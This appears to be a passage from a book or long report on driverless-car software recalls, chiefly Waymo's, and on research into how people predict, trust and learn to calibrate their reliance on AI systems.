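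In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's recall filing attributed this to the car's software, which had classified the crash as a side impact and so moved the car out of traffic. The software applied a reasonable rule to the wrong situation, which James Reason would have called a mistake if a person had done it. People make that kind of mistake too, but a driver who had felt a person go under the car would probably have stayed where they were and got out to look.

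### School buses and a power cut

Waymo's recent recalls show how such faults arise in a large commercial fleet. Its filings do not specify which parts of the software are learned and which are hand-written, so linking a fault to a mechanism often requires some inference.

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused the software to classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Nobody was hit, but police issued 12 citations.

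People also pass stopped school buses illegally, usually from impatience or inattention, but a driver who had already stopped would be unlikely to set off again out of concern for the bus. The priority-vehicle feature caused no such trouble until the prediction method changed, so this is a clear case of an update making a tested system effectively a new product.

Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars in November 2025. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district had reported 19 violations, at least five of them after the company claimed to have fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the correction. The public record does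 not show whether the correction missed some circumstances or a second fault was involved.

In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put traffic lights out of action. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop and take turns with other traffic at dead lights, but many stopped and waited for a remote worker to help, as they do in any unclear situation. According to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, cars stood still for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

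Stopping and asking for help is a good policy when requests come independently. If each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help every ten hours, they make 100 requests an hour, which keeps three or four remote workers busy. A staff of ten can easily cope. But if a power cut makes all 1,000 cars ask at once, the same ten people need more than three hours to answer them. This is a common-cause failure, because the power cut both disables the traffic lights and overloads the workers who are supposed to help cars get past them. Human drivers at a dead traffic light wave each other through, sometimes badly, without needing remote help.

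### Floodwater and freeway construction zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio where the speed limit was 40 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026), but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

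A careful driver would have stopped at the water's edge, although some people do drive into floods and drown. Waymo's software had detected the hazard, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs might not have helped. The fault was that the car slowed down instead of stopping, which is enough for a puddle but not for a flood. The software may have misjudged the depth or treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger, but the filing doesn't give enough information to tell. Waymo left blank the entries for the cause of the defect and any warning signs. By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem, according to KEDT.

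Waymo's problems with closed roads began in the same month and lasted longer. On 11 and 19 April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that in May his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance.

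NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the faults in 3,871 vehicles to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The failure to recognise it could be an effect of distribution shift, since crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many ways, but the filing does not describe the training data. Drunk or distracted drivers also enter construction zones, but a driver who had seen the cones would normally brake, and seven drivers would be unlikely to misread them in the same way on one day.

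Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways on 25 June. From 1 October to 6 November, its cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. The company tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. None of these 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

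### Police officers who override the rules

On 6 November, highway patrol officers near San Francisco were holding traffic so that others could clear debris from Interstate 280. A Waymo car came up to the stopped vehicles and edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, until officers moved to close it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the car then returned to the stopped lane.

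Many people have never seen this manoeuvre either. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first rolling roadblock, in which police cars zigzag slowly across the lanes. He stayed behind them anyway, because it was obvious from the swerving and flashing lights that the police did not want anyone to overtake. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's software failed to identify the patrol cars, or identified them and treated them as obstacles to drive around.

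California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrections in the summer, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped using freeways in other states too, and on 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company still had no lasting fix for closed lanes.

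The second recall followed a collision in May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The car recognised the officer's signal and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and once the junction looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction. Tiền Phong gives at least an outline of the cause, reporting that the software did not reliably keep following an officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Almost any human driver would have assumed that the officer was still there and still wanted them to wait. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

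### A defect in every vehicle

NHTSA's recall form asks the manufacturer to estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. Waymo entered 100% in its recalls over the flood, the construction zones and the school buses. Only one car was swept away in San Antonio, but all 3,791 cars in the flood recall had the same fault and might have been swept away on that road too.

Many mechanical defects affect only some of the cars. If a supplier makes a bad batch of bolts and 2% of 3,791 cars receive one, about 76 cars are defective, but the manufacturer may not know which, so mechanics have to inspect all of them. Inspections and repairs take a long time in a recall as large as Toyota's, which covered 228,000 Sienna vans whose seat backs might unlock in a crash. A faulty design can still put the same mechanical defect in every vehicle, as it did in every early Comet.

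Software recalls differ more clearly from mechanical ones in how the fault is fixed. Waymo restricted all 3,791 cars on the day of the flood without having to contact other owners, because it owns them all. The June update for construction zones reached the whole driverless fleet in two weeks. But a software release can spread a new fault just as widely, as the August 2025 release did with a fault involving school buses. A mechanic who fits one bolt badly endangers only one car.

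### Whether a lower crash rate settles the matter

The main argument for judging driverless cars by their crash rate is that it counts the people who get hurt. Someone injured by a drunk driver is no better off because the cause was familiar. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study, which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

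New kinds of error may also be easier to eliminate. A successful software correction protects every car from then on, whereas each generation of drivers has to learn not to drink and drive. Waymo's problems with school buses and closed lanes weaken this argument, because both came back after the company had announced a remedy.

Crash rates also leave out much of the trouble described here. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides no evidence about freeways. The injury count excludes cars that drove among cones without hitting anyone. It also excludes cases where a stalled taxi blocks an ambulance, even if the patient gets worse. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that each such hold-up takes about 20 minutes to clear, according to GSMinfo.

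A past average is also a weak guide to a rare failure of the whole fleet. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoided 55 serious crashes over several years. If a bad update caused one in every 80 of its 4,488 cars to crash seriously, it would cancel that benefit within days. Nothing close to this has happened, and the company releases updates gradually, which should limit the damage. But a past average is a better guide to the worst week for human drivers, because they could not all acquire the same fault in one week.

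The crash rate is strong evidence for allowing these cars on the city streets where Waymo measured it, but it does not show that they can cope with a closed freeway lane or a citywide power cut. California's regulator made a similar distinction when it banned Waymo from freeways but let it continue on surface streets. San Francisco's city government now considers the cars good in ordinary conditions and unreliable in unusual ones, and keeps them away from large events. Police officers have learned to knock on the window of a stuck, empty car, which makes it call for support.

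## How people predict a machine's mistakes

San Francisco's police learned how to deal with stuck driverless taxis by encountering many of them. Most operators have seen a model get only a few answers right or wrong, and they have to guess from those whether it will manage the next task. They often judge it the same way they judge colleagues.

### What one answer reveals about ability

Suppose a teacher knows that half of her new pupils are strong at maths and half are weak. She gives one of them a single problem. The table shows how often each kind of pupil would solve it, and how likely this pupil is to be strong, given the pupil's answer.

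| Problem | Strong pupils who solve it | Weak pupils who solve it | Chance of a strong pupil after a right answer | Chance of a strong pupil after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 80% | 55% | 9% |
| Hard | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

The teacher learns very little from a right answer to the easy problem, but she learns the most from a wrong one, because strong pupils almost never get it wrong.

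Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge machines in the same way. On their account, a person assumes that a machine has one underlying ability in a subject, so each success or failure changes what they expect of it on every other task in that subject. The person also judges how hard a task is for the machine partly or wholly by how hard it is for people:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

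λ ranges from 0, where the person knows exactly which tasks are hard for the machine, to 1, where they judge entirely by human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux call judging by human difficulty "human projection". They see it as a natural fallback for people who know little about the technology, and say developers encourage it by making AI systems resemble people. Examiners make similar assumptions when they mark standardised tests. These assumptions work well for pupils but can mislead someone judging a machine, because a failure on an easy problem means much less if the machine's failures are unrelated to what people find easy.

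### Expectations of ChatGPT at school mathematics

To test this account, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict a machine's failures. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults online and to ChatGPT 3.5. The adults got 67% right and ChatGPT 82%. The share of people who failed a problem barely predicted whether ChatGPT would fail it, and ChatGPT got roughly a fifth of both the easy and the hard problems wrong. The model is long out of date, but the experiment studied what people expect of a machine.

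The researchers then had 911 people try ten of the problems and estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. The average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But participants overrated it on easy problems and underrated it on hard ones, giving it about a 90% chance on the easiest and 65% on the hardest.

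Estimates for a person fell more steeply, from about 85% to 30%, which could mean that people only partly judge what is hard for a machine by what is hard for a person. However, the estimates from the most optimistic tenth of those judging a person fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT. The gentler slope for ChatGPT may therefore come mostly from a belief that machines are better at maths.

Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to another problem and revised an earlier estimate. As with the teacher's pupils, a correct answer raised the estimate more if the problem was hard, and a wrong answer lowered it more if the problem was easy. The problem's difficulty had a smaller effect after wrong answers. When 10% more people had failed the problem, the estimate rose 1.6 percentage points more after a correct answer and fell 0.8 points less after a wrong one.

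How hard people find a problem is a better guide to a machine's mistakes when all the problems are of one kind, such as the sums that Zhou and colleagues tested. The school problems, however, covered many topics.

### Sixty chances to learn

People might drop a wrong assumption once they have seen enough results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with a game in which participants repeatedly gave a maths problem to either a person or an AI system. The problems came in two colours, with these success rates:

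| Problems | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (easy for people) | 78% | 66% |
| Green (hard for people) | 23% | 66% |

The best policy is to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. With ten problems of each colour, this yields 14.4 right answers on average. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2, and giving everything to people yields 10.1.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI ends up using it for everything or for nothing, and cannot settle on the best policy. If they see the AI beat people on green problems, they conclude that it has more ability and expect it to win on blue ones too. If they conclude that it has less ability, they stop using it and never see the results that would correct them.

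In the experiment, each participant handed over 30 problems of each colour and saw after every one whether their choice had succeeded. They then made a final decision covering ten more of each. For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan and had a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, the researchers described it as a black box and avoided any comparison with a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group chose the best policy (55%, compared with 73%).

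These groups were small. In an earlier round with 309 people, the black-box description again led fewer people to use the AI for everything, but it did not lead more of them to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had not realised which colour was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the later round. The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, but the difference in over-use remained after the researchers allowed for this.

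Overuse also lowered scores in this game by only 1.2 right answers out of 20. The same reasoning could do much more harm where an operator's easy cases carry high stakes.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People also project their own sense of similarity onto machines. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on an American website for parents. Dewey compares a parent's question with a stored list of questions and shows the answer to the closest match. Staff have checked every stored answer, so Dewey's typical error is to give a good answer to a different question.

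Suppose a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back and advice on brands of baby food would be equally useless. But a person might plausibly misunderstand the question in the first way and hardly ever in the second. The researchers collected pairs of real errors made in response to the same question. Parents rated both errors in each pair as equally useless, although one was a much more reasonable misunderstanding than the other.

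They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents five conversations with Dewey. The first three contained useful answers, and the last two contained errors. Half of the participants saw reasonable errors, and the rest saw unreasonable ones. Unreasonable errors reduced trust 75% more than reasonable ones did, and reduced estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more. Participants could then choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, about 15 people (3.3%) in the first group and 6 (1.3%) in the second used the chatbot. These numbers are small, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

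Dreyfuss and Raux consider this reaction a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers were very useful and a bizarre error wasn't evidence that the rest were bad. The parents who lost the most trust had also seen the less dangerous kind of error. Nobody who asked about car seats will act on advice about baby food, but people can believe a wrong answer that is closer to their question.

### From one question to another subject

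The school problems all came from one subject, but people use language models for many. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from one answer to another across 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 of these pairs of estimates.

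For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used mostly those pairs in the survey. According to BERT's predictions, people are more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, if a model correctly answers a simple question about colours, people probably won't change their estimate of how well it answers chemistry questions, but they are more likely to if it gets the colours wrong, just as the teacher learned most from a mistake on an easy problem.

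This way of generalising can make a stronger model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After trying both, a user gives the weaker model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The user concludes that the stronger model is good at maths and gives it all three kinds of problem. If there are equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong. It still produces twice as many right answers as the weaker model, so the user is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

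Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well people's expectations would match each model's answers. For users who hand over any question with at least a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who require a 99% chance, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, as in the exam penalties described earlier. With that weighting, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

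That is a small difference. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and these scores imply that people would give either model a little over a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. The expectations were also BERT's predictions of what people would think, and all eight models are now old. The evidence that people expect too much of a model on the questions it fails is therefore stronger than the evidence that better models make this worse.

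*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a theoretical model of a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each project alongside an AI system. Workers who overrate the system cut their own effort too far, and over some range a larger system then lowers their total output. Workers who underrate it still benefit from a larger system, but more slowly. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real workers, but Qi and Wang also cite a 2025 METR experiment with experienced programmers. The programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster, and afterwards they still believed the tools had saved them time, although they had taken 19% longer.

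### Expecting strengths to go together

An operator who knows that a colleague is good at geography doesn't assume that the colleague also knows about video games. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people make this kind of assumption about a machine. In the study, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that scored about as well as the human partners in each subject.

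On average, the third of participants who never saw the true scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions per set and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. The others, who saw the true scores after every set, corrected their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 questions above a person with the same record.

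The researchers used item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests, to infer how good participants thought their partner was at each subject. The method models a score as ability minus difficulty, with some noise, and here the scores were participants' estimates. A version with four separate abilities fitted better than a version with one, so participants did notice that an AI system was better at some subjects than at others. But they expected its four abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, even though the real pattern was almost the same for both.

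Because of this expectation, participants lowered their estimates for all four subjects after one round with a low-scoring AI. They had already underestimated its maths and its knowledge of video games, so those two estimates became less accurate.

People carried results from one subject to another in the study by Kelly and colleagues, but often declined to in the survey by Vafa and colleagues. This may be because Kelly and colleagues showed people a score for a dozen questions at a time, whereas a participant in the survey saw one answer. The trivia also came from a single quiz, which may have made the subjects seem more closely related than, say, a television comedy and arithmetic.

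### Expecting a machine to share one's preferences

Some tasks, such as deciding how much risk to take with savings, have no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing with others and strategic games, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to expect GPT-4o to choose as they had.

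People project their own preferences onto other people about as strongly as onto AI, but in a repeat of the experiment they predicted other people's choices much more accurately than GPT-4o's. There was no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted its choices better. In contrast, the trivia players in the study by Kelly and colleagues used their own ability as a starting point for judging another person's, but much less for judging an AI's. People may assume that an AI knows more than they do and still expect it to share their preferences.

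A user who makes this assumption may hand over decisions they would do better to make themselves. He and colleagues show with a mathematical model that such users can end up worse off even when an AI system really does get better at matching people's preferences, because they respond by handing over too many decisions.

### Consultants on the wrong side of the frontier

Skilled professionals also misjudge what a model can do. In a field experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2023, management consultants worked on business tasks, some with access to GPT-4. According to He and colleagues, the model did well on some tasks and poorly on others that looked much the same, and access to it could make the consultants' work worse on tasks that were beyond it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between these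 two kinds of task. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the worse work to consultants who misjudged which side of the boundary a task was on.

The mental model described above explains the consultants' difficulty. Someone who has just watched GPT-4 handle a demanding task would be right to trust it with a similar one if it were a person. Dreyfuss and Raux also cite a 2023 study in which radiologists received high-quality AI predictions but became no more accurate, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

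### After a mistake

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion". People stopped using fairly simple algorithms after seeing them make even minor mistakes, and judged them more harshly than they would a human adviser. High expectations may be part of the reason. A single error disproves an estimate of 100%, and in the school mathematics study, 43% of the estimates for ChatGPT were exactly 100%, compared with 14% of those for a person.

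Other researchers have found the opposite, that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's or fail to notice its errors. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that human projection could help explain both findings, because people overrate a machine after seeing it solve something hard and underrate it after seeing it fail at something easy.

If so, errors on easy tasks should lower people's opinion of a machine more than errors on hard ones. In a 2022 study, Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues found that people thought a model less accurate when it failed on cases described as easy than on ones described as difficult or impossible. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested whether such impressions also affect what people will pay to use a tool in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026).

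In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the descriptions themselves and earning 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and got a try. The best strategy under this rule is to bid exactly what a try is worth, so someone who expects a 60% chance of success should bid 30 cents.

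As expected, people bid less after seeing more errors. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But bids depended little on whether the errors were on simple diagrams (23 cents on average) or complex ones (25 cents), and that gap could easily be due to chance.

### Unlike a person, but predictable

Anthis and colleagues explain this result by separating two things that affect how people respond to an uneven tool. Alignment is how well the tool's successes and failures match what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. A tool that matches expectations becomes clear after a few examples, but a surprising tool can also become clear if its pattern is obvious or the user has enough practice.

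People readily rely on calculators, whose abilities are very different from a person's, because they know exactly what a calculator does. The participants may have understood the diagram tool in a similar way. They saw the ten diagrams in rough order of complexity, with all the errors at one end, and then a summary of the results. Failing on the simplest diagrams was strange, but that pattern was as easy to see as failing on the hardest.

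The experiment by Anthis and colleagues may also have missed a real effect. In the school mathematics study, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. With a reward of 50 cents, a 5-point difference in the chance of success is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, so it could easily have missed one that small. The bids were also averages over diagrams of varying complexity. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams might have bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average much the same.

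Participants also answered questions before and after the task about how useful they expected AI to be, and errors on simple diagrams lowered these expectations more than errors on complex ones did. The earlier experiments had found the same effect on beliefs, but here it did not clearly carry over to bids. In the parenting study it did carry over to behaviour, perhaps because the errors there were much odder, such as giving advice on baby food to someone who wanted a car seat. A flawed drawing of a simple diagram is still recognisably an attempt at it.

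People may also be getting used to AI systems that fail at easy tasks. Anthis and colleagues found that among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on complex ones. Participants who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

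They propose a further experiment in which the errors occur at random or depend on something obscure, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect a hidden pattern to discourage people more than errors on simple diagrams did. Such a pattern would also be closer to most operators' experience, since a model's failures at work seldom match the difficulty of the task.

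## Teaching operators when to rely on a system

People who start out judging a machine as they would a colleague can learn better expectations, but using the machine is often not enough to teach them. The goal of teaching is for operators' reliance to match what the system can do in the case at hand. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See describe trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They call trust calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. They say trust has poor resolution when, for example, an operator trusts a 99% reliable tool only slightly more than a 70% reliable one.

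In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways operators misjudge when to rely on a system. Misuse is relying on a system too much, as when a radiologist accepts a mistaken "all clear". Disuse is neglecting a system that would have helped, as when a radiologist ignores its alarms because some earlier ones were false.

### Scoring reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Testers can count both errors by comparing each decision with the correct answer. How often an operator agrees with the system is a poor measure of either error, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will usually be right without having judged anything.

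*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system's advice was right 75% of the time. The table shows what participants did with every 100 pieces of advice.

| Advice | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right (75) | 54.2 | 20.8 |
| Wrong (25) | 15.3 | 9.7 |

They accepted 72% of the right advice and 61% of the wrong advice. The difference of 11 percentage points measures how well they told the two apart. It would be zero for someone who accepted everything or decided by tossing a coin.

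The study's main score is the percentage of advice that participants either accepted when it was right or rejected when it was wrong. They scored 63.9%, but would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice without using their own judgement. A tester should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately.

### What ordinary use doesn't teach

Suppose an operator has seen 300 outputs and all of them were right. By the rule of three, the system's failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The operator knows even less about unusual conditions. A condition that arises in 2% of cases will have come up about six times. If the system was right all six times, its failure rate in that condition could still be as high as 39%, because a system that fails that often has a 5% chance of getting all six right.

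This assumes that the operator finds out whether each output was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people repeatedly discussed questions with an AI adviser. They adjusted their reliance to the quality of its advice only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. At work, feedback is often missing for the most important errors. A radiologist may hear about patients who later had a biopsy, but not about a tumour that both the radiologist and the aid missed.

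Operators also check a system less when it has a good record, which researchers call automation complacency. Supervisors likewise stop rereading the files of a colleague who is always right, but that colleague can warn them when a case is unfamiliar. Complacent operators may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Automation can also erode the skills operators need when they take over, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When a machine does the routine work, the operator has to monitor it and step in when something unusual happens. The operator gets less practice as the automation improves. Yet the remaining cases are often the hardest, so an operator who takes over may need more skill than someone who did the whole job by hand.

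### Learning where a system fails

An operator who knew which kinds of cases a system gets wrong could focus on those. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They studied how people learn this boundary using a game in which an AI system called Marvin labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or sound.

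Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label from the system, Marvin, and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead pay for a perfect answer, which left them with nothing for that object. Accepting a label therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Defects were random, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to label the objects themselves. They saw the result of every decision.

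One player had a version of Marvin that failed on every small circle. She first learned to reject small red circles and then lost money on small blue ones. After learning to reject those too, she made a mistake on another red one. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter.

Players earned more when a single combination of two features, such as red and square, predicted Marvin's errors than when there were two such combinations. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible rules to consider. When Marvin made errors only inside the boundary, players improved steadily, even if Marvin was sometimes right about objects inside it. But when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the boundary and 15% of those outside, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close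 to 50%.

That last result matters most for real systems, whose errors are rarely limited to one kind of case. The payments may partly explain it. Accepting an object outside the boundary was worth 4 cents when Marvin was always right there, but only 1 cent on average when it was wrong 15% of the time, so players had less to gain from learning the rule. Bansal and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter of the 25 players in each condition, so the results probably overstate how well the average person would do.

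Knowing when a system is likely to fail can help operators work around the failure as well as decide when to override. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people worked with AI players in a battle game. The researchers had sabotaged the AI players to stop attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the team had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood the fault could lure enemies out of that corner and keep using the AI. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent system may make a better partner than a more capable one that is hard to predict.

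### Teaching with examples and rules

A trainer can choose cases that show operators where a system becomes unreliable, rather than waiting for them to discover it. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for choosing these cases. The method simulates a learner who applies the lesson of each example to similar cases, and repeatedly adds the example that would most reduce that learner's mistakes.

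They tested it with questions about Wikipedia passages and a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people each worked through nine examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. They then saw two more examples that showed where the lesson applied, along with typical words from that topic, and wrote down a rule. In the test that followed, they could answer each of 15 questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer.

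Only 25 of the 50 people wrote rules that named the right topics. Others wrote rules that were too broad, such as "AI is good at people", or unrelated to the topic. The people with accurate rules scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their final answers matched the correct ones, compared with 53.5 for the rest. The rules may not have caused the whole difference, because careful people may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

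The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, almost the same as an untaught group's 57.6. The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because the untaught group could see the AI's answers during the test. Taught participants did better on questions they answered themselves, but worse on those they handed over to the AI. Some who had written accurate rules didn't always follow them.

Half of the participants had failed to find the rule, so the next step was to write it for them. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded how people performed a task with and without AI. A program then searched for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and the program refined the description by looking for cases outside the group that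 fitted it and cases inside the group that didn't. Each rule combined a description with advice to use or ignore the AI in those cases.

Training on these rules made people 5.2% more accurate at spotting traffic lights in noisy road pictures. It had no effect on accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. Showing people the recommendations during the MMLU task without training made them less accurate.

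The joint accuracy of a person and a model may be a poor test of such teaching, because people can learn where the model fails and still not know the right answer themselves. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) proposes scoring how well people predict the model's failures instead. By this measure, descriptions of a language model's failures improved people's predictions in ten MMLU subjects but worsened them in four. One likely reason for the mixed results is that people have to decide whether a new question fits a description, which is easier for "night-time pictures" than for a type of reasoning.

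### Learning to correct a model's confidence

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to discount a consistently overconfident AI system, as they can with an overconfident colleague. Each of the 200 participants completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a brief animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI system judged most common and its stated confidence. They guessed whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue.

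The AI was right half the time in every version, but the confidence at which it became more likely right than wrong varied.

| Version of the AI | More likely right when confidence is | Correct guesses, trials 1–10 | Correct guesses, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | below 50% | 42% | 69% |

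To describe what people had learned, Li and Steyvers fitted this formula to their guesses:

log-odds that the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of its stated confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The number b measures a participant's general trust in the AI, and w measures how much attention they pay to its confidence. After each trial, the formula adjusts both numbers in proportion to how wrong the participant's expectation was.

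With the overconfident AI, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.5 to 2.8. When the AI was 60% confident, a typical participant therefore estimated its chance of being right at about 70% at the beginning and 32% at the end. Such answers were actually right about 1% of the time, so people had learned to distrust them but still overestimated their accuracy.

Many people could not learn the reversed version, in which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. By the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group were still getting at most 60% of their guesses right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

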